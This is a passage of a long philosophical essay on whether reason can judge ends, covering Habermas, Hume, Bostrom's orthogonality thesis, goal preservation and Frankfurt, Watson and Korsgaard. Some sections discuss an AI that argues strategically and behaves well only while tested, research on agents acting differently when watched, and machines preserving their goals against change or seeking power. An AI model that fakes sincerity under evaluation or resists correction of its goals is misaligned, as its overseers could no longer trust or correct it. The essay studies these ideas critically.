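Communicative action works through what Habermas calls validity claims. When a doctor tells the manager that a glaucoma patient must be seen first because the patient is losing her sight, the doctor makes three claims at once: that the patient is losing her sight (truth), that the manager ought to comply (rightness), and that the doctor means what she says (sincerity). The manager can reject any of these by answering that the latest scan shows no change, that other patients have an equal right to go first, or that the doctor only wants to help a friend. By speaking, the doctor implicitly guarantees that she could give reasons for her claims if asked.

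The claim to rightness matters most for judging ends. On Horkheimer's account of subjective reason, people can dispute the scan, but "the manager ought to comply" comes down to what somebody wants or gains. Habermas treats that statement as a claim the doctor can defend, or fail to defend, by argument.

His evidence that every utterance carries exactly these three claims is weak. Dorschel points out that a listener can also reject a remark for its volume or style. Joseph Heath argues that perhaps only the claim to truth is essential to meaning, since a visitor can understand a sign forbidding conversation on the ward without knowing what would justify the rule. Habermas also held that strategic speech depends on communicative speech, because a liar succeeds only if his listeners think he is honest. Most commentators think he failed to prove this, and one of them, Steinhoff, thinks that communicative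 rationality reduces to instrumental rationality. But to answer Horkheimer, Habermas needs only the weaker claim that people can sometimes settle by reasons what they ought to pursue.

### The conditions of fair argument

When someone disputes a claim, people can stop acting on it and argue about it instead. Habermas calls this discourse. Speakers must not contradict themselves, and they must assert only what they believe and justify it on request or explain why they won't. Everyone who can speak and act may take part. Anyone may introduce or question any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to prevent this.

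Real discussions never fully meet these conditions. But if someone locks half of her plan's opponents out of a meeting, the meeting's endorsement doesn't show that the plan is good. Habermas thinks anyone who argues in earnest already assumes this, because she has to suppose that only the better argument will count.

Under Habermas's discourse principle, a norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. For moral norms he adds a stricter test, the principle of universalization. Everyone concerned must be able to accept, freely and jointly, the foreseeable consequences for each person's interests and values if everyone followed the norm. One person can apply Kant's test of universal law alone, but Habermas wants the people concerned to argue about the norm together so that they can correct one another's guesses about what they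 need.

On Habermas's account, people can compare two aims that don't both serve a third by asking which one everyone affected could accept as the basis of a common rule. Horkheimer thought subjective reason could not make this comparison.

### A clinic judges its own end

Suppose an eye clinic has one final end, to save as much sight as possible, and its staff give every available appointment to whichever patient would otherwise lose the most sight. They invite patients to a meeting about how to save more. Most of the talk is about means, such as evening clinics and a faster scanner.

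Then a woman who is completely blind says that she has waited fourteen months with a painful eye. Under the clinic's rule she will always come last, because she has no sight left to save. A manager wonders whether treating her pain early might free staff time for other patients. She replies that this is the wrong question, and asks what reason the clinic could give her for accepting a rule under which her pain never counts. A surgeon says that going blind is worse than being in pain. She agrees, but that only justifies putting sight first in most cases, not ignoring pain altogether. The surgeon tries to imagine accepting the rule if he had lost his own sight, and can't. A glaucoma patient, worried about losing her place, asks how many appointments are at stake, and learns that it is four a week. The meeting settles on a new end, to save sight and relieve suffering, and on a rule that nobody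 in severe pain waits more than two weeks.

The people at this meeting judged the clinic's end by whether everyone affected could accept it, and then they revised it. An instrumentalist will say that the staff already cared about pain and the meeting only reminded them, which may well be true of the surgeon. But besides saying what she wanted, the blind woman claimed that the others had no good reason to refuse her, and the decision depended on whether she was right.

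In his early writings Habermas criticized two ways of avoiding such an argument. Decisionists treat people's values as brute facts, which leaders can only choose between or add up. A vote at the clinic would probably have gone against the blind woman, because few of its patients are in her position. Technocrats treat the end as an objective necessity and ask experts how to reach it. An expert with a good scheduling program could have drawn up an excellent timetable that left her out.

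### Whether agreement makes an end right

Everyone might have accepted the clinic's original rule, including the blind woman, who had grown used to coming last. If their agreement had made the rule right, nobody could later have called it a mistake. Christopher McMahon, a critic discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds a further difficulty. If a norm is valid only when everyone jointly judges it to be, each participant has to wait for all the others before she judges, and so has no reason to reach a verdict from her own point of view. People who argue about a rule must therefore be arguing about something besides whether they will agree. The surgeon gave way because the rule ignored the woman's pain for no good reason, a fault it had before the meeting began.

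It is more plausible to treat agreement as evidence. If the people a rule burdens have been free to object, and nobody can find a good objection, we have some reason to think the rule is sound. Habermas's wording supports this reading, because he asks what people *could* agree to in a fair argument, whereas actual people may agree from habit or ignorance. A norm is then right if it would stand up to fair argument, and actual agreement is fallible evidence that it would.

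But if the test of an end is what people could accept under ideal conditions, a careful person might be able to apply it alone. Habermas already has to let participants speak for people who can't attend, such as those not yet born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this much idealization almost erases the difference between a real dialogue and an imagined one. Some difference remains at the clinic, where the surgeon had never thought of the blind woman's complaint until she made it.

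### What the procedure takes for granted

The rules of discourse express moral values, since they require people to treat one another as equals and take one another's needs seriously. Habermas originally hoped to derive the principle of universalization from these rules and a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm, so that even a moral sceptic would have to accept it. Almost none of his readers think the derivation works, and he gradually retreated to calling the principle the hypothesis that best explains how people argue about morality. Seyla Benhabib recommended openly adding universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity as moral premises. Amy Allen objects that his supporting assumptions about modernization treat European modernity as the most advanced stage of a learning process.

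Sade's Juliette shows how much depends on these premises. If she argues seriously with a victim about whether cruelty is permissible, she may have to treat the victim as someone entitled to answer. But she doesn't contradict herself if she refuses to argue, or if she loses the argument and carries on. Habermas would reply that nobody in a modern society can give up arguing altogether, because people need language to coordinate what they do. That is probably true, but Juliette can reason with her accomplices and ignore her victims. The procedure gives her a reason to stop only if she already thinks she owes them a justification. This is a substantial value, though people who disagree about many other ends can share it.

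Personal aims are harder for Habermas than shared rules. He separates moral questions, about what is equally in everyone's interest, from ethical questions, about what a good life is for a particular person or community. A woman deciding whether to spend ten years studying the violin can talk it over with friends who share her values, and may discover that she wants something else. But she doesn't need everyone's consent, and moral argument can only limit how she pursues her aim.

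Benhabib, Hilary Putnam and others deny that anyone can separate the two kinds of question so sharply. The people at the clinic could hardly have decided whether its rule was fair without some view of how much pain matters in a human life. Habermas himself acknowledged a "remnant of the good at the core of the right". But he still leaves much of Horkheimer's problem unsolved, because many of the ends people live for are personal.

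### A system that argues in order to win

Suppose the hospital's scheduling program could talk, and chose each sentence, as it chooses each appointment, by how much it raises the share of patients seen on time. It would often tell the truth, because managers stop listening to a program that misleads them. It would answer objections politely and concede a point when that would win trust. Habermas calls speech latently strategic when a speaker lets listeners believe, wrongly, that he is trying to reach an understanding with them. If the managers thought the program was arguing in good faith, all of its speech would be latently strategic.

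If a manager argues that sight matters more than punctuality, the program can use her argument only as information about her. It might infer that she is thinking of changing its objective and look for a reply that will reassure her. Her argument cannot count against U₁, because the program scores every possible reply, including "I agree", by U₁.

The managers can't tell whether the program is sincere by asking for better arguments, since it may argue better than they do. Nor can the program prove its sincerity with another argument, because it could have chosen that one for effect too. They have to look at how it responds to objections. A speaker who is open to argument volunteers facts that weaken her own case and doesn't use a bad argument even when it would persuade. If she loses, she changes what she does, even though her original aim suffers and nobody would notice if she didn't change.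 The managers could argue the case for follow-up patients until the program says it agrees, then check whether the next month's appointments match what it said. But a strategic speaker that recognises a test has good reason to behave well until the test is over.

Philosophers and computer scientists have begun to ask similar questions about language models, programs that learn to write from very large amounts of human text. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on Robert Brandom's view of meaning as participation in giving and asking for reasons, and argues that artificial communicators cannot take part in that practice at all. Language models do produce reasons on request, so a defender of this view has to show that the models are not answerable for those reasons in the way a human speaker is.

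A model's style is weak evidence of its intentions, because a model that sounds as if it wants to build trust may only have learned how people sound when they do. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, simulated discussions from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. They compared human and model counter-arguments, focusing on successful ones, for signs of intentions such as conveying knowledge, building trust or signalling similarity. Training on human preferences led models to mirror the human patterns, which Dönmez and Falenska think could make people more susceptible to the models' influence.

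Comparing watched and unwatched behaviour is more promising. According to *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), language-model agents adapt strategically rather than sustain communicative action in settings that suggest institutional evaluation. The paper raises the possibility of a "Habermasian moderator", a system that would keep an argument fair whether or not anyone was watching. However, a change of manner under observation is weak evidence of strategy, because a junior doctor also speaks more formally in front of an inspector and may mean every word. The evidence would be much stronger if a model accepted an objection when it seemed to be watched and then ignored it when it seemed to be alone.

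## The instrumentalist view that an end is judged only by other ends

Instrumentalists would say that the blind woman changed the eye clinic's rule by appealing to the staff's existing wish to treat patients decently. On their view, if the staff had cared only about sight, no argument could have made her pain matter to them.

### Hume, Russell and Simon

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He divides reasoning into two kinds. The first, demonstration, deals with relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and doesn't move anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debts. The second discovers causes and effects, which matter only to someone who already wants or fears one of them.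 Learning that a reminder two days ahead fills more appointments won't move a person who doesn't care whether the clinic is full. Hume concludes that reasoning alone can't start an action, and that it can't stop one either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse.

Hume's second argument is that a passion can't conflict with the truth because it represents nothing. A belief, by contrast, represents how things are and is false if they are otherwise. He claims that his anger no more refers to another object than his thirst or his height does. This goes too far, because people are angry at someone or about something. But a follower of Hume can concede this and keep the main point. A manager who believes that a growing queue is shrinking is mistaken, but she makes no mistake in wanting it to shrink.

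Hume held that a passion can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that won't work. Even then, the fault lies in the belief. He writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or to prefer what he knows to be his own lesser good. Since he doesn't make even survival or profit a requirement of reason, he is more consistent than subjective reason as Horkheimer pictured it, which treated the wish to secure one's position as though it were part of reasoning.

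Hume argues that when people feel reason has overruled a desire, they are mistaking a calm passion for reason. Calm passions such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children can direct what someone does while producing hardly any feeling. Hume would say that benevolence moved the surgeon at the clinic, who gave way quietly after thinking about the blind woman's complaint. This explanation is hard to test. Hume says that people know calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel, so the action a passion is supposed to explain is also the main evidence that it exists.

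Bertrand Russell, whom Horkheimer had criticized for inconsistency, endorsed Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions. In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, Russell (1954) defines reason as the choice of the right means to an end one wishes to achieve. A traveller who wants to reach New York should board the plane for New York, not the one for Constantinople, but reason didn't make him want to go. Russell considers an aim irrational only if nobody could achieve it.

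Russell thought that even this modest kind of reason protects people against demagogues. Anyone who opposes it, he argues, must want people to choose means that won't achieve the ends they profess. Some people choose such means because they are deceived, like a crowd that follows a dictator against its own interests. Others choose them because their real ends differ from the ones they profess. Russell describes a schoolmaster who thinks of himself as benevolent but enjoys caning boys. To reconcile the two, he persuades himself that caning reforms the boys, and he is furious when a psychiatrist tells him that it doesn't.

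This is a fair reply to Horkheimer's example of the groups who would gain from abolishing majority rule, since such groups usually need other people's support and often get it by lying. But if the schoolmaster accepts the psychiatrist's evidence, he still has to choose between kindness and caning, and he can't use reason, as Russell defines it, to decide which to give up. Russell hoped that people would feel more compassion, which he counted as an emotion.

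The economist Herbert Simon called reason "wholly instrumental" in his book *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), saying that "at best it can tell us how to get there". The engineer Boris Smus quotes both remarks in his notes, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*. Simon also thought that people fall far short of the expected utility formula, which he called the Olympian model. It requires a well-defined utility function, a definite set of alternatives and consistent probabilities for all future events. People instead attend to one or a few problems at a time, think up some alternatives and look for facts, and their emotions help determine what they attend to.

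Simon's account of attention improves the instrumentalist's description of the clinic. The surgeon may have cared about pain for years without thinking about it while he was discussing scanners. If so, an argument about ends could work by shifting people's attention from one end to another, which would feel to them like a discovery.

### The regress of standards

Suppose the hospital managers want to know whether U₁ or U₂ is the better utility function for the eye clinic's free appointment. U₁ counts only whether the new patient is on time, while U₂ also counts the glaucoma patient's sight. The managers can use either function to score the choice of U₁ and the choice of U₂, with the same probabilities as before.

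| Managers' choice | Scored by U₁ | Scored by U₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Install U₁ | 1 | −9 |
| Install U₂ | 0 | −2 |

Each function comes out best when judged by its own values. The managers cannot break the tie by comparing 1 with −2, because the two functions use different scales. Multiplying every value of U₁ by 1,000 would not change any of that program's choices.

The managers need a third standard. If they use the number of patients who keep their sight, U₂ is better. But that standard is itself a utility function, and someone can ask why the managers should use it. They might answer that sight lets people work and recognise their friends, and then someone can ask why those things matter. In practice people stop asking long before this, because they share the ends they have reached. Where they don't, Hume thinks the questions end at something a person simply wants, with nothing left to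 assess.

The regress shows that nobody can reach a verdict without a standard, but concluding that every standard is an end requires a further premise. Habermas's test, whether everyone affected could accept a rule, doesn't seem to be an end. Sade's Juliette could apply it correctly, report that her victims would refuse, and carry on without caring. The regress therefore better supports the claim that judging an end won't lead an indifferent agent to revise it than the claim that nobody can judge an end at all.

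Beliefs face a similar regress, since people defend one belief by citing another, yet few conclude that all beliefs are equally good. Instrumentalists can reply that acting on false beliefs eventually leads to failure, as when a bridge collapses, whereas someone could set out to destroy the world and succeed. Horkheimer would say that suffering shows an end to be bad, much as the collapse shows a belief to be false. But suffering would not show this to Juliette, who enjoys causing it.

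### What criticism remains possible

Instrumentalists can still check an end. In Hume's example, a person wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and stops wanting it once someone convinces him that it isn't. Instrumentalists can also find that an end is unattainable, or that pursuing it does too much harm to other ends, as the waiting-time target did in Bristol.

Ends can also be inconsistent with each other. Russell borrows the word "compossible" from Leibniz for desires that can both be satisfied. A cotton grower and a cotton cloth maker can both get rich, but two candidates for the American presidency can't both win. One person's desires can also conflict, as when someone wants to get drunk tonight and be at his best tomorrow morning. Russell thinks a wise society would encourage compossible purposes, because people would probably be happier. He judges ends by their compatibility,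 and judges compatibility by happiness, which is another end.

Preferences can also run in a circle. A manager might prefer Saturday clinics to evening clinics, evening clinics to buying operations from a private hospital, and private operations to Saturday clinics. She might also be willing to pay £100 to replace any plan with one she prefers. If she starts with private operations, she will pay to switch to evening clinics, pay again to switch to Saturday clinics, and pay a third time to go back to private operations, which leaves her with her original plan and £300 less.

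This procedure, called a money pump, shows that something is wrong with her preferences, but not which of the three she should change. It also works as a criticism only because she wants to keep her money. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs, which a bookmaker can exploit with a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Agents who never bet, or who don't expect to meet such a bookmaker, may lose little by leaving some of their beliefs inconsistent, and they save the effort of sorting them out. Consistency is therefore also a means, though a useful one for most ends.

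### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom extended the separation of reasoning from ends to machines. In his orthogonality thesis, he claims that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A highly intelligent machine might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, or making paperclips.

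Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is close to what Horkheimer called subjective reason. Bostrom chooses this sense because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, whether or not they deserve to be called rational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although he will mind the agony as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan very well and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Müller and Cannon object that the case for AI risk also needs a wider notion of intelligence.

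The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and ends are possible, and Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated ends, and one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also denies that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine whatever end its designers chose. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) connects the thesis with Hume and concludes that beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. This conclusion goes further than the thesis, because a combination of great intelligence and a terrible end could be possible and yet rarely result from the methods people use to build machines.

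Hume's theory of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis. If beliefs never move anyone without a desire, no discovery about what is good could give a machine a new end. But Bostrom remarks that the thesis "does not presuppose" Hume's theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. Bostrom adds that objective moral facts could exist that move anyone who fully understands them, and that a superb planner might be unable to understand them. The forum post *the domain of orthogonality* objects that self-motivating moral truths would rule out many of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals. That would follow only if skill in planning brought knowledge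 of those truths.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that "freely vary" is ambiguous in the statement of the thesis. In the weak version, for more or less any pairing of an intelligence level with a final end, there is some environment in which an agent could have both. In the strong version, an agent could have both in any environment. The paper argues only against the strong version, on the ground that some environments give a clever agent good reason to change its end.

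### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep its end

A machine that can rewrite its own program faces the same choice between utility functions as the hospital managers. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to keep its end or replace it with preserving ecosystems. As illustrative figures, it expects 1,000 clips to exist if it keeps its end and 10 if it switches. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and since it hasn't switched yet, its standard is still the number of clips:

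EU(keep) = 1,000

EU(switch) = 10

A goal-directed system that judges a new end only by its current one keeps the current one. It may know that switching would save forty forests, but saving forests counts for nothing under its current end. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) presents the reasoning this way in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Bostrom calls the result goal-content integrity, and it is also commonly called goal preservation.

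The reasoning doesn't depend on the particular figures. Call the machine's present utility function U and the proposed replacement V. If the machine keeps U, it will later choose the available act with the highest expected U, whereas if it switches, it will choose the one with the highest expected V. When the machine scores both acts by U, the second can at best tie with the first. So the machine gains nothing by switching, provided that the same acts would be available, with the same results, whichever function it had.

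Goal preservation applies only to final ends. The maximiser will drop an instrumental end, such as buying steel, as soon as it finds a better way to make clips. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving a final end may be more fundamental than survival, because a program can make exact copies of itself, and a copy with the same end will keep pursuing it.

### When changing an end serves it

Häggström describes a case in which the same reasoning leads the maximiser to give up its end. A more powerful AI, whose end is to preserve ecosystems, captures the maximiser and reads its program. If the maximiser refuses to adopt ecosystem preservation as its end, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser agrees because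 doing so will result in more paperclips.

The system would obey even if it had some doubts about the threat. Suppose it puts the probability of a bluff at 0.05, and expects refusing to yield 10¹⁸ clips if the threat is a bluff and none if it is real.

EU(comply) = 10¹⁷

EU(refuse) = 0.05 × 10¹⁸ + 0.95 × 0 = 5 × 10¹⁶

Complying brings twice as many expected clips as refusing. Refusing would be better only if p, the probability of a bluff, were above 0.1, because p × 10¹⁸ would then exceed 10¹⁷. Häggström adds that the maximiser obeys under both classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It seems not to obey under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory whose proponents wanted agents to be able to protect themselves against this sort of blackmail.

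Most people would think the maximiser's new end is better, but the maximiser hasn't judged its old one to be bad. It stopped caring about paperclips because it expected that to lead to more paperclips. It has changed its end, but this doesn't count as revising it, because the only standard it used was the end it was giving up.

Miller and colleagues collect many more cases. They state three conditions under which an agent is likely to want to change its utility function: it expects the change to produce better results as judged by its current function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe what its function is. A machine much more powerful than everyone around it doesn't meet the second condition, so it keeps its end.

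One of their examples is a promise. A machine tells Alice that it will reward her if she plays nice. Alice can foresee that once she has done so, the machine would lose something and gain nothing by rewarding her, so she plays mean. She could have trusted the machine if it had visibly given itself a strong aversion to breaking its word. A similar change makes threats credible.

Changing its own ends can also help an agent bargain. When two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents would get nothing. A machine might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, but it would then have to distinguish blackmail from ordinary trade, such as a barista refusing to hand over a latte without $3.95. A paperclip maximiser that expects enemies might publicly make itself hate green paperclips, so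 that its enemies would make green paperclips to hurt it and thereby increase the total number of paperclips.

Other exceptions don't depend on influencing anybody. Bostrom mentions agents that have preferences about their own ends, and agents that discard part of a utility function because it isn't worth the resources needed to store it. Miller and colleagues also describe an ontological crisis, in which an agent discovers that its end makes no sense. For example, a machine whose end is to get as many souls as possible into heaven might learn that heaven doesn't exist. This comes closest to criticism of an end, and it is the kind Hume allowed, since the end rested on a false belief.

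Changes that each look sensible can add up to disaster. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, and both agree to value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree. The paperclip maximiser has accepted each change willingly and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change conditional on never accepting a later one that was worse by its original standard.

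Since a smarter agent will usually understand game theory better, an agent's ends in these cases depend partly on its intelligence. This refutes the strong version of the orthogonality thesis. But it gives little reason to hope that intelligence brings good ends, because the same reasoning might make a machine honest in one setting and vengeful in another.

### Survival and power as means

Bostrom's second thesis is that some instrumental ends are useful for almost any final end, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, preserving one's final ends, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose final end was to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources, because it could use them to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

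Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims that this thesis conflates: that power would help an agent reach its ends, and that the agent would pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Inferring the second claim from the first is much safer when an agent has a single end, because robbing a bank would not conflict with anything else it cares about.

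Bostrom reaches a result similar to Horkheimer's, though he doesn't cite him. Both describe a kind of reasoning that has no ends of its own but tends to serve survival and power. In Bostrom's account, however, survival remains a means, whereas Horkheimer thought that people in modern societies come to treat self-preservation as the purpose of everything else.

Miller and colleagues describe machines that more closely resemble Horkheimer's people. They imagine many equally advanced machines competing for resources, where any machine slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. Each machine gains a small advantage by caring a little less about its original end and a little more about influencing the others. If the machines can't agree to stop, the survivors will have sacrificed almost everything they cared about except survival. Competition causes this loss, as it does in the economy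 that Horkheimer and Adorno described, so a paperclip maximiser with no rivals would keep its end.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine concerned only with paperclips couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real end would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. Miller and colleagues treat wireheading the same way. A machine wireheads when it tampers with the internal counter that measures its progress instead of making progress. They conclude that its end must have been a high number on the counter all along.

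Anyone who reasons like this can explain every possible change of end, just as Hume could attribute any calm decision to a calm passion. Goal preservation then predicts nothing unless someone states the machine's end before seeing what the machine does. Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he was defending.

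The calculation with 1,000 and 10 clips rests on the same assumption, since the machine uses one function to score every option, including changing that function. Miller and colleagues cite a basic theorem of economics, that a rational agent's preferences can always be represented by a utility function, but this describes the agent's preferences at one time. Someone could have consistent preferences on Monday and different, equally consistent preferences on Tuesday, and the theorem would not imply that the change was irrational.

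Goal preservation is therefore a sound conclusion about systems that treat their own utility function as something their actions can affect and use that function to decide whether to change it. The hospital's scheduling program, by contrast, cannot represent the fact that it runs on U₁, so it will not resist when the managers install U₂. Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals. Everitt and colleagues report the engineer Eric Drexler's view that AI could reach superhuman intelligence without containing any agent that plans to achieve a goal. They also report a worry that companies won't be able to resist building planning agents, which would be much more useful.

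### Whether people have fixed final ends

People fit the theory less well than paperclip maximisers do. Bostrom observes that people often let their ends drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those ends are. His example is somebody who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, predicting that she will come to value the child for its own sake. A strict maximiser of her present ends would count much of that future devotion as a loss. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to become a person who cares about someone in this way, or that she may want the experience of being a parent and accept that it will change her ends. Either could be true of a particular parent, but in many cases the only evidence that she had such an end would be the decision itself.

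Häggström thinks it debatable whether people have final ends at all. He attributes their flexibility to confusion. Because they lack a machine's clear view of its goals, they try one aim after another until one suits them. This describes many people, but it poses a problem for instrumentalists. A woman who tries law, hates it and becomes a gardener has compared two ways of living, and if she had no settled final end, she can't have used one to compare them.

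An instrumentalist can say that a person judging a career in law has many ends of moderate strength, such as company, money and being outdoors, and judges law by all the others together. This is the more plausible form of the view. It replaces a chain that stops at one final end with a group of ends, any of which the rest can outweigh. But goal preservation then applies much less to people, since none of their ends is secure. Nothing outside the group can count against it either, so this view gives no grounds for criticising a man whose ends are all cruel and fit together well.

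Häggström considers a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin one of the best human approximations to a machine's dedication to its goal. Yet many addicts crave a drug and wish they didn't. Hume could call this a conflict between a violent passion and a calm one, and say that which one prevails depends on the person's character and mood. But on his view the wish to stop is just another desire, often the weaker one, so he couldn't say that reason supports it.

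## Reflective endorsement and the Kantian reply

Harry Frankfurt thought that an addict's wish to be free of a craving is more than a rival desire, because it is a desire about the craving itself. He based a theory of what a person is on this idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). If Frankfurt is right, people can take sides among their desires instead of just acting on the strongest. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, later argued that nobody can even reason about means without taking sides in this way.

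### Frankfurt's wanton

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take heroin. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may arrange things so that he can't. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire move a person to act. A man has one if he wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work rather than by his desire to go to the pub.

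Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. It acts on its desires without caring which of them moves it. He counts very young children and all animals that have desires as wantons, and thinks some adults may be too. He contrasts two addicts who have the same irresistible craving. One hates his addiction and always struggles against it without success. The other, a wanton, may also feel torn between taking the drug and avoiding it, but he does not care which desire he acts on.

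Frankfurt's wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, but he ignores the question of whether his desires are desirable. The hospital's scheduling program fits this description closely, if its pursuit of U₁ counts as a desire. It compares thousands of possible rotas by U₁ but has no attitude toward its use of U₁.

A paperclip maximiser that can rewrite its own program is harder to classify. It prefers acting on its desire for paperclips to acting on a desire for healthy ecosystems, and it will take precautions to preserve that preference. The preference is a second-order volition by Frankfurt's definition. Frankfurt also describes a third addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would do all he could to revive his craving if it began to fade. The maximiser behaves the same way when it protects its goal.

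Frankfurt can't exclude the maximiser by saying that its preference has a poor basis, because he allows second-order volitions to have any basis. He says that people may form them capriciously, and that they need not express a moral view. The maximiser would therefore count as a person in his sense, although it has never asked whether paperclips are worth making. Since its second-order volition comes entirely from its first-order end, it will never turn against that end the way the unwilling addict turns against his craving.

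### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could also be a wanton about his second-order desires. The unwilling addict wants heroin but also wants that desire to lose, and Frankfurt thinks he identifies himself with the second want. But a second-order volition is itself a desire, so to add it to the conflict is, Watson writes, "just to increase the number of contenders". If a third-order desire has to support it, the same question arises about that desire.

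Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He held that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so she can properly refuse to consider whether she wants to want to want it. Watson replied that stopping there is arbitrary. He argued that if the commitment is what matters, it could just as well be a commitment to a course of action, which would make the higher-order desires unnecessary.

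In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared the committed person to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop once he is confident that further checks would agree. But a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it. Someone who is confident that she would keep endorsing a desire has learned only that her attitudes are stable, and a fanatic's attitudes can be stable too.

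Watson's own theory rests on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. His examples are a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees anything good in what they want. They give it no weight, even before they consider the reasons against it.

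Watson distinguishes two kinds of want by their origin. An appetite or a passion arises and persists whatever the person thinks of its object, whereas other wants arise because she judges something to be worth doing. In his terms, her valuational system is the set of considerations behind her judgements about what to do, and her motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, or nobody would believe that she held those values. They differ in the unwilling addict, who is moved to take the drug even though he judges that he should not.

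Watson connects this with decision theory. On Hume's view, reason takes U as given, whereas on Plato's view, the rational part of the soul also ranks the outcomes and can itself move a person to act. Watson defends a modest version of Plato's view. He also thinks people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only rarely which of their desires they would like to act on. The surgeon at the eye clinic, for example, thought about a blind woman's pain and not about his own psychology.

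The paperclip maximiser has only one source of motivation, so it has no inner conflict. But Watson attributes a single source of motivation to both animals and God. Animals act on appetite and perhaps passion, while God, as traditionally conceived, acts only on his judgement of what is good. A system without inner conflict may therefore have judged its end perfectly, or it may not have judged it at all.

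Instrumentalists will ask why Watson's values are anything more than long-lasting desires. He admits that this is hard to answer, but suggests that a person's values are the ends and principles she would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. He adds that she can distance herself from some of these only from the standpoint of others, since someone who rejected all of them at once would have no standpoint left. An instrumentalist who thinks a group of ends can be used to assess any one of its members could accept nearly all of this.

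Calm and honest people may also hold values that somebody else planted in them. Watson raises this problem in his introduction to *Free Will*, using the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from birth to want the lives it gives them. Such people might have effective second-order volitions, and Watson concedes that the problem affects his own theory as much as Frankfurt's. The problem would be worse for machines, because engineers could install an end and a favourable opinion of it at the same time.

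### Korsgaard's argument

Frankfurt and Watson tried to show that people can do more than reason about means. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, instead asks why reason requires people to take the means to their ends. This is the one norm that instrumentalists usually accept, and most philosophers find it obvious and argue only about whether reason requires anything else.

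One of her examples is Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections now if he is to live past fifty. He wants to live, and he knows that the injections would work, but he has a horror of needles and refuses. Most people would say that Howard is failing to take the means to his end. Korsgaard argues that a follower of Hume can't say so. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A norm can guide people only if they are able to violate it.
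2. Suppose that a person's end is simply whatever her desires move her to pursue.
3. Then someone who knowingly doesn't take the necessary means to a thing isn't pursuing it, so it isn't her end.
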